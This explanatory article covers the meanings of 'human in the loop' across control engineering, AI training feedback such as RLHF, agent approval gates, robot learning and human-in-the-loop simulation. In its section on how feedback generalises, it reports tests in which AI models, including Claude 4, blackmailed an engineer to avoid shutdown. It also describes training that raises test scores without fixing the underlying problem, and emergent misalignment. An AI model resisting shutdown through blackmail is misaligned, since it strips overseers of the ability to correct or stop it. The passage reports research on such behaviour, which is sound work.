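# The Meanings of "Human in the Loop" in Machine Learning, Testing and Operations

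## What the loop is and where people enter it

"Human in the loop" describes an automated system in which a person takes some part. Control engineers, AI developers, militaries and regulators all use the phrase, but the parts they have in mind differ widely. Suppose a company says there is a human in the loop of its refund agent, AI software that reads customers' complaints and pays money back. That is true if people rated the software's answers during training, if customer-service staff tried it in a simulator with invented customers and payments before the company switched it on, or if a clerk has to approve each payment before it goes out. Of these people, only the clerk can stop a payment to the wrong customer, because the others finished their work before the customer complained.

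### The control loop

The loop is a concept from control engineering, and a thermostat is a simple example. A sensor measures the temperature of a room, and a controller compares the reading with the set point, which is the temperature somebody chose on the dial. If the room is too cold, the controller switches on a heater. The heater is the actuator, the part that physically changes something. As the room warms, the sensor sends new readings back to the controller, and this return path makes the system a loop.

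*Control Loop*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a loop with the same parts in the same order. In Caltech's teaching pages, a system is closed loop while its parts form a cycle, and open loop once something breaks the cycle. A heater on a timer is open loop because it comes on at six in the morning however warm the room is.

A person can stand in for the controller. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) describes monitoring systems in which the sensors are not directly connected to an actuator. For example, a sensor reports that a server room is too hot, and someone in the control centre reads the alert and turns on an auxiliary air conditioner. NIST counts this as a system with "a human in the loop". The person is literally part of the loop, since the reading has no effect unless they act on it.

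More often the loop runs by itself and the person works above it. Industrial loops can repeat every few milliseconds, too fast for anyone to take part in each cycle, so operators change the set points and tune the controller from a screen. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, drew this arrangement as two loops with a computer between them. In the lower loop, the computer sends commands to the machinery and receives measurements from it. In the upper loop, a human operator sends commands to the computer and receives reports. Sheridan listed the operator's jobs as planning the task, teaching it to the computer, monitoring the execution, discovering when the computer fails or finishes, intervening in an emergency, and learning from experience. For example, an operator on a ship might show an undersea robot arm how to unscrew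 a nut, then press a button to start the arm and watch it work with a stop control in reach.

On Sheridan's list, the operator does the learning, whereas in machine learning people supply the feedback and the software changes in response. This difference causes a good deal of later confusion.

### Being kept informed

The loop means something different in office English. *The American Heritage Idioms Dictionary* dates *in the loop* to the 1970s and defines the loop as a circle of people among whom "information or responsibility circulates". That definition could include having a say in decisions, but a colleague who asks you to "keep me in the loop" usually wants to be copied on the emails.

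Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) base much of their argument in *Humanwashing* on this difference. The title is their word for mentioning human involvement to make a system sound safe. They point out that being kept in the loop implies that the person will not normally need to act. A person in a control loop normally does need to act, because each pass through the loop ends in a decision that changes what the machine does. A manager who receives a list of yesterday's refunds is in an information loop. The manager may find the list useful and phone someone about it, but no refund depends on the manager reading it.

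Wilson and colleagues also make the more radical argument that most AI decision systems contain no loop, so nobody can be in one. Sheridan's robots sent measurements up and received instructions back, which formed a real loop. Software that scores loan applications draws data from many places and sends a decision to the applicant, but nothing routinely goes back to the sources. They conclude that the loop metaphor obscures what people do in such systems. This seems right for one-off scores and predictions, but it is less convincing for AI agents, which do have a return path.

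### Training, testing and runtime

Any AI product is built on a model, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, distinguishes the model from the system that a customer uses. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. With the refund agent, raters influence the model during training, whereas the clerk deals with the whole system, including its connection to the company's bank.

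The same report divides development into six stages, from collecting data to updating a product after release. Three periods are enough to show where people enter the loop.

Training is when developers adjust a model's parameters. They first have the model process huge amounts of text, images or other material, then refine it with narrower methods, some of which reward the outputs that people prefer. At this stage, people supply labels, ratings or corrections that developers use to change the parameters. In this report, "training feedback" means these labels, ratings and corrections.

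During testing, developers find out how the model or the finished system behaves before they rely on it. A person may operate or oversee the system while its surroundings are simulated. This is called human-in-the-loop simulation. The tester can make real decisions about simulated customers and money.

Runtime is the period in which a deployed system handles real inputs and produces real effects. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) places human oversight in this period and divides an agent's runtime into three phases: specifying the task, acting, and inspecting the result. Some people at runtime have runtime authority, the power to permit, stop or change what the system does. Others do fallback work, completing tasks when the software fails or its confidence is too low. For example, a remote operator takes over when a driverless car meets a situation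 it cannot handle.

The periods overlap in practice. Developers go back and forth between training and testing until the results satisfy them, and after release they often collect users' reactions and train the model further. A clerk who rejects a refund stops that payment, and the rejection may also be used to train a later version of the model.

The word "loop" fits training better than it fits most deployed software, because people respond to outputs, the model changes, and people respond to the new outputs. Wilson and colleagues accept this use as legitimate, but add that nobody designs a learning loop to provide oversight. Ratings collected during training can make bad refunds rarer, but they don't let anyone block a particular one.

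### What an agent adds

An agent is a system built on an AI model that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives the most popular definition as agent = model + harness, where the harness is all the software around the model. The model receives a context, which for the refund agent would hold the customer's message, the company's instructions and a description of the available tools. It produces only text. When that text contains a request in the right format, such as one to refund a certain order, the harness carries out the request and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there.

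Such a request is a tool call, a single action that an agent requests from other software, such as sending an email or making a payment. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) sorted 177,436 publicly available agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 by what they do. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent. Most action tools serve medium-stakes tasks such as editing files, though some carry out financial transactions. Software development accounts for 67% of all the tools, so a refund agent is not typical, but it is a good example here because the effect of each call is easy to see.

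An agent closely resembles the thermostat. Its perception tools act as sensors, its action tools as actuators, and its model and harness together as the controller. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) also applies the word "controller" to agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the cycle as gathering context, taking action and observing the outcome. Each action's outcome goes back into the context for the next, which provides the return path that Wilson and colleagues find missing elsewhere.

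This loop needs no person in it. The refund agent can look up an order, issue a payment, read the confirmation and move on to the next customer unwatched. To give a clerk authority over payments, someone has to build in a point where the clerk can intervene, most obviously between the model's request and the harness's execution of it. The harness can hold the tool call until the clerk approves it (a gate), or execute it by default while giving the clerk a control that stops the process (a switch). In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) treat these as different in kind because only the gate requires the person to act. A clerk who reads the agent's summary at the end of the day has neither, because the payments have already gone through.

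### Definitions that run the meanings together

IEEE's *Human In The Loop*, a reference entry from the engineers' professional association, does not keep these positions apart. It begins with one broad definition, in which a person inside an automated process supplies judgment, validation or corrections that the system cannot reliably produce. It then covers data labelling, oversight of autonomous machines, simulators and decision support side by side. Each description is sound, but the entry presents pilots in a flight simulator and workers labelling photographs as applications of a single idea, and leaves the reader to work out that neither group controls a system in service.

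*What is Human-in-the-Loop?*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), goes further and merges the meanings in one sentence. People in these systems "may provide guidance, correct errors, or make final decisions". Because of the "or", a system qualifies even if people corrected errors during its training and were not involved afterwards. *What is Human-in-the-Loop?* also says that high-stakes tasks will benefit from human judgment and oversight, but that would follow only if people were still present when those tasks came up.

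Some academic usage is wider still. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) extends the loop to requirements, design, development, deployment, use, operations and governance. The aim is reasonable, since early decisions limit what a supervisor can do later. But under this definition almost any product would have a human in the loop, including the refund agent, because someone wrote down its purpose.

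Part of the explanation is historical. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) identifies three lineages that have converged in today's agents. Aviation contributed the operator who must prevent unintended harm. Here the paper cites, among other works, Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on how automation erodes the skills of the people who supervise it. The debate over autonomous weapons, including a 2012 Human Rights Watch report, contributed the person who authorises consequential actions. Machine learning contributed the person whose interactions help to train the model. The account is brief and relies more on references than on a worked-out history. It also leaves out simulation as a separate lineage, although pilots trained in simulators long before there were AI agents to supervise.

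Still, it describes the clerk's position well. When the refund agent asks for approval, the clerk is expected to catch mistakes and authorise the payment, and the company may keep the answer as training data. Mitchell and colleagues see a danger in combining these jobs. A tired clerk approves quickly, and if the developer treats each approval as evidence of success, further training can favour confident, easily skimmed summaries that make it harder for the next clerk to spot a refund that should not go out.

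## People who label data and give feedback during training

Most people who supply training feedback are contractors who label messages, compare answers or demonstrate a task before any customer uses the trained model. In *Society-in-the-Loop*, Rahwan (2017) counts hiring workers to label data as a simple form of human-in-the-loop machine learning.

Suppose the refund company wants software that separates refund requests from other messages. A worker labels a message "refund", while the model gives that label a probability of 0.6. A loss function measures the gap between the prediction and the label, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. Over thousands of labels, the predictions move towards the workers' judgments. The workers don't choose how the parameters change, and they usually don't see the software in use.

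### Who chooses the examples

Labels cost money, so it matters which items people label. *Human-in-the-loop machine learning* (Mosqueira-Rey, Hernández-Pereira and colleagues, 2023) divides the field by who controls the learning process. In active learning, the system keeps control and chooses what to ask people. In interactive machine learning, users and the system work more closely together. In machine teaching, experts in the subject are in control.

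Active learning suits a company with a few labelled messages and a huge pile of unlabelled ones. A basic version runs as follows:

1. People label a small starting set.
2. The training algorithm fits the model to all the labels collected so far.
3. The model predicts a probability for each possible label of every unlabelled item.
4. The software calculates the entropy of each prediction and selects the item with the highest.
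5. A person labels that item, and the software adds it to the labelled set.
6. The cycle returns to step 2, until the budget runs out or accuracy on a separate test set stops improving.

Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is. The formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each label and the sum runs over all labels. If there are two labels and the model gives one of them a probability of 0.51, the entropy is just under the maximum of 1 bit. At 0.95, it is about 0.29 bits. The software therefore sends the 0.51 message to a person to label before the 0.95 message, because its label should provide more information.

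Choosing the messages with the highest entropy can miss confident mistakes. If the model gives a probability of 0.95 to the wrong label, the entropy is as low as if that label were right, and the person may never see the mistake. Some messages also have high entropy because they are hopelessly ambiguous, and labelling them does little to improve the model. Developers can reduce both problems by adding some randomly chosen items, though this requires more labelling.

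Interactive machine learning gives the person more say over what to correct. A manager might move a few misfiled complaints into the right folder, watch the software re-sort the rest, and correct whatever still looks wrong. The exchange is quick and the corrections are small. This method can help when examples are scarce, as with rare diseases, because an expert can contribute knowledge that is missing from the data.

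Rahwan's everyday example is the button that marks an email as spam, which lets many users help train the filter. Rahwan classes this as active learning, but under Mosqueira-Rey and colleagues' division it looks closer to interactive learning, since users decide for themselves which emails to mark. Pressing the button moves one email to the junk folder, and it also supplies a label that may affect how the filter treats millions of others, though the user has authority over only the one email. Stübinger and Grosch, in *Closing the AI-Loop*, use "Human-in-the-Loop" for feedback in both training and decision-making, and the spam button involves both.

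In machine teaching, an expert who knows the right answer picks the examples that will convey it, which can reduce the number of examples needed. As a simplified case, suppose the refund agent may pay claims up to some limit without further checks, the limit is a whole number of pounds from 1 to 1,000, and the software has to learn it from examples marked "pay" or "don't pay". An expert who knows that the limit is £200 needs only two examples, £200 marked "pay" and £201 marked "don't pay". An active learner, which chooses the amounts for a person to label, can start with £500 and halve the remaining range with each label, so it needs about ten examples. If the examples arrive at random, it takes about 1,500 on average to get both £200 and £201.

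Real tasks are rarely this simple. The expert has to know the answer and have a fair idea of how the software will generalise from the examples, which is hard with a large neural network. The toy problem also assumes that every label is correct. If the expert has misread the refund policy, machine teaching will teach the software that mistake just as efficiently.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

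Some tasks, unlike deciding whether a message is a refund request, have no single correct answer. People can still say which of two replies to an angry customer they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, turns such comparisons into a training signal. Researchers first developed it for simulated robots and Atari games. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied it to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and called the result InstructGPT. The models are long out of date, but the paper explains the method unusually clearly.

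OpenAI hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test. They began by writing good answers to prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on these answers, which covered about 13,000 prompts.

For the next step the contractors ranked answers that the models had written. Each prompt came with between four and nine answers. A ranking of four contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so one task produced many comparisons. The developers used rankings for about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a score r. The scores are meant to satisfy

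P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z).

If two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers the first is 0.5. If the first scores 1 point higher, the chance is 0.73, and if it scores 3 points higher, the chance is 0.95. Adding ten points to every score would not change these predictions, because they depend only on the gaps between scores. The loss for each pair is −log σ(r(w) − r(l)), where w is the answer that the rater preferred and l is the other one. If the preferred answer scores 1 point higher, the loss is 0.31. If it scores 1 point lower, the loss is 1.31 and training adjusts the parameters more.

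In the last step, the language model wrote answers to about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm changed the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm maximised

r(x, y) − β log(π_new(y | x) / π_old(y | x)).

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, π_new is the probability that the current model gives that answer, and π_old is the probability that the earlier model, trained on the demonstrations, gave it. The second term penalises the current model for drifting away from the earlier one, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is needed because the reward model only estimates what people like, and a language model that optimises this estimate too hard can produce answers that score well but that people would dislike.

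No person rated anything in this last step, and the contractors' preferences reached the language model through the reward model. So even within training, "human in the loop" can describe people who influence a model indirectly.

Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. They also preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only what is in the source, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Bias did not improve significantly. Some reading and translation scores fell, but the developers recovered much of the loss by mixing pretraining text back into training.

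Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure aligned the model with the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their labellers and researchers. They did not claim to have captured human values in general. The labellers were not the users, so they had to guess from a written prompt what its author wanted, and they could guess wrong.

### How much of the feedback still comes from people

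Human ratings are slow and expensive, so developers have found substitutes. One is AI feedback, in which a model evaluates answers against written principles. In 2022, Anthropic introduced a version called constitutional AI, which used a model's comparisons for harmlessness but kept human comparisons for helpfulness.

Another substitute is a reward that software computes by checking the answer, for example by running code against tests or comparing a sum with the known result. The Chinese company DeepSeek relied on such rules to train the reasoning of R1-Zero, which it released in January 2025. For its fuller model, R1, it still used reward models of human preference for general requests where rules couldn't grade the answers. For the refund agent, software could likewise check that a payment matches the order record, but it couldn't easily judge the quality of the accompanying apology.

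By 2026, AI models were also writing much of the material for alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic made one such dataset for its Claude models, based on Claude's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should act. Claude wrote scenarios in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, improved the prompts, drafted replies, and then rewrote each reply to fit the relevant part of the constitution. A model trained on the finished dataset misbehaved in about 1% of the test scenarios, compared with 19% when the replies were not rewritten.

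People still wrote the constitution, designed the process and chose the tests, but nobody had to rate each reply in this dataset. Human preferences also remained part of Claude's training. Kutasov and colleagues mention a preference model that Anthropic uses for RLHF, and they say that during Claude 4's training, most of the data meant to make it helpful, honest and harmless was standard RLHF data from chats. They don't say what share of the judgments came from people.

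Designing alignment training no longer requires a person at every step. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents invent training methods to reduce ten problems, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour and checked its scores on public benchmarks. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not help. Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose these problems because benchmarks for them already existed, so the result is weaker evidence about problems that nobody knows how to measure.

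The move away from human ratings was large but uneven, going furthest where a program could check the answer or a model could apply a written principle. People increasingly influence training by deciding what the principles and tests contain, and one sentence in a constitution can affect far more answers than one contractor's ranking.

### Robots that learn from interruptions

Robot learning is a borderline case, because the person who gives the feedback may also be holding the controls.

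The simplest way to teach a robot by example is to record a person doing the task and train a model to copy the recorded actions. But a small error can move the robot's arm somewhere the person never put it. The model then has no example to copy, and its next error is likely to be larger. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell analysed this problem in 2011 and proposed a method called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The robot acts, the software records the situations the robot gets into, and an expert gives the right action for each. The model then trains again on the dataset with these corrections added, and the cycle repeats.

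In the worst case, if a copying model errs with probability ε at each step, its total loss over T steps can grow in proportion to εT². With DAgger, it grows roughly in proportion to εT, provided that an expert could recover from any single mistake with little further loss. For a task of 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, that is the difference between 100 and about 1.

In the original method, the expert can supply the right actions after a trial, but later versions let a person take over during it. In HIL-SERL, a 2024 system by Luo, Xu, Wu and Levine, a real robot arm practises a task by reinforcement learning while an operator watches. When the arm is about to make a mistake, the operator steers it with a handheld device and then lets go, and the software stores the intervention as training data. The arm learned tasks such as inserting computer memory and fitting a timing belt with near-perfect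 success after one to two and a half hours of practice. On average, it succeeded about twice as often as models that only imitated people and worked 1.8 times as fast.

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, applied a related idea to a much larger model, π*0.6, in November 2025. The model learned from its own attempts and from corrections by people who took control of the robot. On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled the work done per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

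During training, the operator can stop the robot arm from making a bad movement. Each intervention also changes the parameters that will guide the arm's later attempts. If the manufacturer then sells the robot without an operator, only the change to the parameters remains.

### From past feedback to later actions

If RLHF training found the exact optimum of the reward and penalty in the InstructGPT formula, each answer's new probability would be proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(r/β). Suppose that for a certain kind of message the refund agent has two possible responses and pays the wrong customer one time in 100. If β is 1 and the reward model scores the correct response five points higher, the optimum would cut the error rate to about one in 14,700. The agent would still make about seven wrong payments over 100,000 such messages, which the raters would not be there to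 notice.

The same arithmetic applies when the reward model is mistaken. If it scores the wrong payment two points higher than the right one, perhaps because the accompanying message sounds more helpful, the error rate rises from 1% to about 7%. These numbers are only illustrations, because real training doesn't reach the optimum. Still, the multiplier is never zero, so this kind of feedback can make a wrong payment very rare but can't rule it out.

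The scores also depend on raters who disagree with one another. The people who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed on 72.6% of comparisons, and a separate group of raters, who had not taken the screening test, agreed on 77.3%. The reward model predicted the choices of the raters it had learned from with 72.4% accuracy, about as well as another rater would have. Its accuracy fell slightly, to 69.6%, for raters whose choices it had not trained on. The separate group also liked InstructGPT about as much as the original raters did, so the model had evidently learned more than the particular tastes of a few contractors. But a single score doesn't show where raters disagreed, and a customer whose view was in the minority gets an agent trained to favor the opposite view.

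Some judgments were too hard for the raters to make. Ouyang and colleagues at first asked them whether an answer was potentially harmful, then dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the answer. A rater looking at "Your refund is on its way" has the same difficulty, because the text doesn't show whether the right customer is getting the money.

A more serious limit is that raters can only judge the situations developers show them, so good behaviour has to generalise to the rest. Kutasov and colleagues studied a case where it didn't. Earlier tests had shown that AI models, including Claude 4, sometimes behaved very badly when acting as agents in fictional dilemmas. Some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers think the main cause was that most of Claude 4's alignment data came from chats in which the model had no tools.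 Such data had been enough for a chatbot but did not prepare the model to act as an agent that could send emails.

They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant faced a similar temptation and refused it. This lowered the average rate of misbehaviour on three tests only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples reduced it to about 1%.

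Training on 3 million tokens (pieces of text, often a word or part of one) of advice to users worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of examples that resembled the test. This is impressive because the model only advises users on their dilemmas in the advice data, yet it still behaved better when it had tools and faced temptation itself. The model trained on the advice data also did best overall on a broader automated audit.

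Training on cases like the test improved the test score without improving the results of separate audits, so developers could lose the test as a warning sign while the problem remained. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such cases, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained with the newer methods.

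Opus 4.5 scored zero on Kutasov and colleagues' tests of agent misbehaviour, but they say they can't rule out harmful actions in situations the tests don't cover. They also don't expect the methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if other parts of its training reward cheating. Most of the experiments used Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and other companies might get different results.

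Kutasov and colleagues found that training on documents about Claude's constitution, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and that the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, which tested a related method, reports that the effects of documents about misaligned AI tended to disappear after the model was trained in reasoning. In realistic chat and agent tests, it made little difference whether the documents described good or bad AIs. The two companies used different models, documents and tests, so one result doesn't refute the other. But a developer can't assume that the effects of such documents will last through later training just because they did in someone else's experiment.

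What a model learns from feedback also depends on what it learned before. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about how they were supposed to behave, then gave both the same alignment training. The models could end up with different values. A company could therefore reuse a good set of ratings on a new model and get an agent that behaves differently from the old one in cases the ratings don't cover.

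The effects of feedback can spread too widely as well as too narrowly. In an interview with Qureshi, Owain Evans, who directs the research group TruthfulAI, describes emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads it to misbehave in unrelated ways. Evans's leading explanation is that the training sometimes changes the model's idea of the character it is playing. If that is right, careless ratings that reward the refund agent for small lies could also change how it behaves in tasks unrelated to refunds.

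Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey wants to use interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, to predict the effects of training. The team also wants to catch misbehaviour as it happens, during training and after release, even when the model's written reasoning gives no sign of it.

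## Hardware and people inside a simulation

Engineers who build cars and aircraft often test a new system in stages, replacing a simulated part with a real one each time. A carmaker with a new anti-lock brake might go through four:

1. The controller and the car both run as software models. Nothing has to happen in real time, so engineers can try thousands of emergency stops overnight.
2. The actual program replaces the model of the controller, which exposes bugs and rounding errors that the design didn't contain.
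3. The program runs on the physical control unit, which engineers wire to a computer that simulates the car. This is hardware-in-the-loop simulation.
4. A driver sits in a mock-up, presses a real pedal and watches a simulated road. This is human-in-the-loop simulation.

The last stage might show that drivers lift their foot because the vibrating pedal feels broken, which testing the control unit could not reveal. The order isn't fixed, and designers often put people in a rough mock-up early, when the design is still easy to change. A company with a refund agent has no special hardware to test, so it can skip the third stage.

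### A deadline every millisecond

SEBoK's *Hardware-in-the-Loop Testing* (2025), a glossary entry from a reference work on systems engineering, defines this kind of test as a dynamic simulation in which one or more actual components operate together with simulated ones. The real component sets the pace. Suppose the brake's control unit reads the wheel speed and updates its command every millisecond. One cycle then goes like this:

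1. The simulator produces the electrical signal that a real wheel-speed sensor would send.
2. The control unit reads the signal, calculates that the wheel is about to lock, and commands a valve to release some brake pressure.
3. The simulator measures that command and works out how the pressure, tyre and wheel would change over the next millisecond.
4. The simulator sends the new wheel speed before the control unit takes its next reading.

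The control unit doesn't wait for the simulator, so if the simulator needs 1.3 milliseconds, the unit reads the old wheel speed again. It may then release more brake pressure because the wheel seems not to have responded. The engineers are then testing the unit on a brake that is slower than the real one, so they can't trust a pass or a failure.

Every calculation must also finish on time, so a good average speed is not enough. If the calculation normally takes 0.4 milliseconds but one in every thousand runs late, the simulator misses a deadline about once a second. Engineers may therefore simplify the simulated car until even the slowest calculation finishes on time, which makes the simulation somewhat less accurate.

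### One abbreviation for two tests

The glossary of NAFEMS, an international association for engineering simulation, abbreviates both hardware in the loop and human in the loop as "HITL". It defines the hardware version as a simulation that "incorporates one or more actual operational components within a virtual simulation environment". The human version "incorporates real time human interaction alongside virtual components of a system model". If a supplier reports that a controller passed "HITL" testing, a reader can't tell whether a person operated it during the test.

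The same glossary lists clearer abbreviations, with HIL or HWIL for hardware and HuITL for humans. It also includes hardware tests that run step by step during development, so not all hardware tests have a deadline like the brake's.

ACM SIGSIM's *Human-in-the-Loop Modeling and Simulation*, a page from a computing society's simulation group, uses the phrase mainly as another name for simulation-based training, in which people learn to fly an aircraft, direct air traffic or manage an emergency. Evaluating a proposed design is a secondary use. "Training" here means that the person improves while the simulator stays the same, whereas training feedback changes the model. One session can both train people and evaluate a design, but the results are then harder to interpret, since people may do better with a new design only because they have had more practice.

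### Why delay matters when a person has the controls

A person doesn't need a reply within a millisecond, but a late one still affects how they steer. In the 1960s, the engineer Duane McRuer proposed the crossover model to describe a pilot who keeps correcting an error, such as an aircraft's nose drifting off target. Jackson, in *Measuring Human Performance with a Parameter Tracking Version of the Crossover Model*, describes it as a gain, an integration and a pure time delay:

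Y_p·Y_c ≈ ω_c·e^(−τs)/s

Y_p describes how the pilot turns an error into a movement of the controls, and Y_c describes how the aircraft responds. τ is the delay in seconds, and s is the variable engineers use to analyse signals by frequency. Together, the pilot and aircraft correct most of an error that changes more slowly than the crossover frequency, ω_c, and little of one that changes faster.

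The model describes the human and the machine together because people adapt to what they are controlling. A lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare presents them as a team. If the stick sets the aircraft's rate of movement, the pilot behaves roughly like a simple gain with a delay. If it sets the acceleration, the pilot has to anticipate. The pilot and aircraft together behave much the same in both cases.

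The integration makes a repeating correction lag a quarter of a cycle, or 90 degrees, behind the error. The delay adds another 57.3 × ω_c × τ degrees at the crossover frequency. If the total reaches 180 degrees, each correction arrives when the error has already reversed, and the correction makes it worse. The distance from that point is the phase margin:

phase margin = 90° − 57.3° × ω_c × τ

MathWorks, which sells simulation software, says a pilot's delay is typically 0.1 to 0.2 seconds and allows crossover frequencies between 1 and 10 radians per second. With a crossover frequency of 4 radians per second and a delay of 0.2 seconds, the phase margin is about 44 degrees. If the simulator adds a lag of 0.1 seconds, the margin falls to about 21 degrees. The margin reaches zero at a total delay of 0.39 seconds, and the pilot and aircraft then oscillate.

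A pilot can recover the lost phase margin by reacting more gently. To get back to 44 degrees despite the simulator's lag, the pilot has to lower the crossover frequency from 4 to about 2.7 radians per second. The researchers would then see sluggish flying and might blame the pilot or the aircraft when the cause is the simulator's lag.

A simulator can also mislead by having too little delay. In its landing tests, the Space Shuttle orbiter made four free flights without trouble, but on the fifth it oscillated in pitch and roll as the pilot tried to correct it. One suspected cause was delay in the control system. In a later simulation, adding delay made such oscillations more frequent, and reducing it eliminated them. The oscillations might not have appeared in a simulator without that delay.

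These figures approximate the size of the effect. *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots* (2019) restricts the model to frequencies around the crossover. *Operational basis for crossover model conformance during compensatory tracking* (2021) notes that a person's delay varies and that people trade performance against mental effort. A tired pilot, for example, may accept a larger error to avoid working harder, and the equation doesn't capture this because its values are fixed.

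### Air traffic controllers in simulated airspace

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs simulations with air traffic controllers to see how new procedures and tools would work. *Human-in-the-Loop Simulation Experiment of Integrated Arrival/Departure Control Services* (Hah, Willems and colleagues, 2017) studied what controllers could do when bad weather blocks routes around Atlanta. The method section lists eight controllers from regional centres and two recently retired ones from Atlanta's approach control, although the acknowledgments mention twelve.

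The workstations imitated the real screens, keyboards and radio links. When a controller told an aircraft to turn, a "simulation pilot" at another workstation answered by radio and entered the manoeuvre into the software that generated the traffic. Retired controllers also ran some neighbouring sectors, so only some of the people in the simulation were its subjects.

Hah and colleagues compared current practice with four alternatives. One gave arriving traffic more airspace, one ran arrivals and departures side by side, and two stacked them, with arrivals either above or below departures. Flights took less time under the new procedures. With the stacked routes, however, controllers talked to pilots more often and for longer, and deviated from procedure more often. They also liked these routes least, especially with arrivals on top. Measuring only flight times would have missed these problems.

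*Validation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Contingency Procedures and Requirements Terminal Human-in-the-Loop Simulation* (Thompson, Sollenberger and colleagues, 2019) examines unmanned aircraft that lose the data link to their pilot on the ground. The aircraft then follows a preset route, but the controller may not know which one. Thompson and colleagues put these routes into the same format as the published procedures controllers already use for ordinary flights.

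Five pairs of controllers tried this in twelve scenarios where the link failed during departure, arrival or cruise, and in a baseline scenario for each phase. The researchers measured the controllers' workload and how often aircraft came too close, for how long and by how much. The controllers rated the procedures as effective, and Thompson and colleagues concluded that the format was viable, though some airports might need their own version. The pilots could still talk to the controllers throughout, so the result doesn't cover an aircraft that also loses its voice link.

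The third study, *Optimization of Air Traffic Control Information Presentation* (Zingale, Woroch and colleagues, 2021), tested tools by adding several planned functions to the controllers' existing display, including conflict warnings, rerouting and text messages to pilots. Half of the sixteen controllers had at least 15 years' experience, and half had five years or less. Each worked moderate and busy traffic, both alone and with an assistant, while the researchers tracked their eye movements and recorded their brain activity.

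The controllers had more difficulty when traffic was heavy or when they worked alone. Their pupils were also wider in heavy traffic, a sign of higher workload. They made some use of the new tools but complained of confusing symbols, cluttered screens and awkward commands. They used the tools more when they had an assistant.

### What a small test can find

Ten or sixteen people is a small sample. If a fraction p of all controllers would run into a certain problem, the chance that at least one of n participants does is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With sixteen participants, there is a 97% chance of seeing a problem that affects one controller in five, but only a 15% chance of seeing one that affects one in a hundred. With ten participants, there is a 6% chance that none will struggle with a procedure that a quarter of all controllers would struggle with.

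The formula also assumes that the participants are typical. In Zingale and colleagues' study, the experienced controllers reported more difficulties than the newer ones, so a test with only newer controllers would have made the tools look better.

Tests that involve people are hard to repeat exactly. Researchers can load the same traffic twice, but two controllers will give different instructions in the first minute and face different situations from then on. A controller who repeats the test may remember what is coming.

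Realism is another weakness, because everyone involved knows that no real aircraft can crash. Taking measurements during a simulation can make it less realistic still. Linda Werfelman's article *In the Loop* (2014) describes an FAA and NASA study in which pilots flew a small jet alone in a simulator and rated their workload on a device during the flight. The researchers admitted that this could make the flight feel less real and add to the workload they were trying to measure. They still collected the ratings during the flight because pilots would remember their workload less accurately afterwards.

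These are good reasons not to treat the numbers as precise, but they matter less when the aim is to find problems. An automated test can confirm that a symbol appears in the right place, but only a controller can discover that it is confusing. Even in a small sample, one controller misreading the symbol is enough to show that it can be misread.

### Drivers and driving algorithms

Before building a new road design, highway agencies also want to know how people will cope with it. *InterSim* (Jiang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses virtual copies of unusual road junctions to study this. Either a person with a steering wheel and pedals or a driving algorithm can drive through them. Both connect to the simulator at the same point and send the same kinds of throttle, brake and steering commands, so researchers can compare them under identical conditions. Jiang and colleagues call InterSim a human-in-the-loop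 simulator, although no human is in the loop when the algorithm drives.

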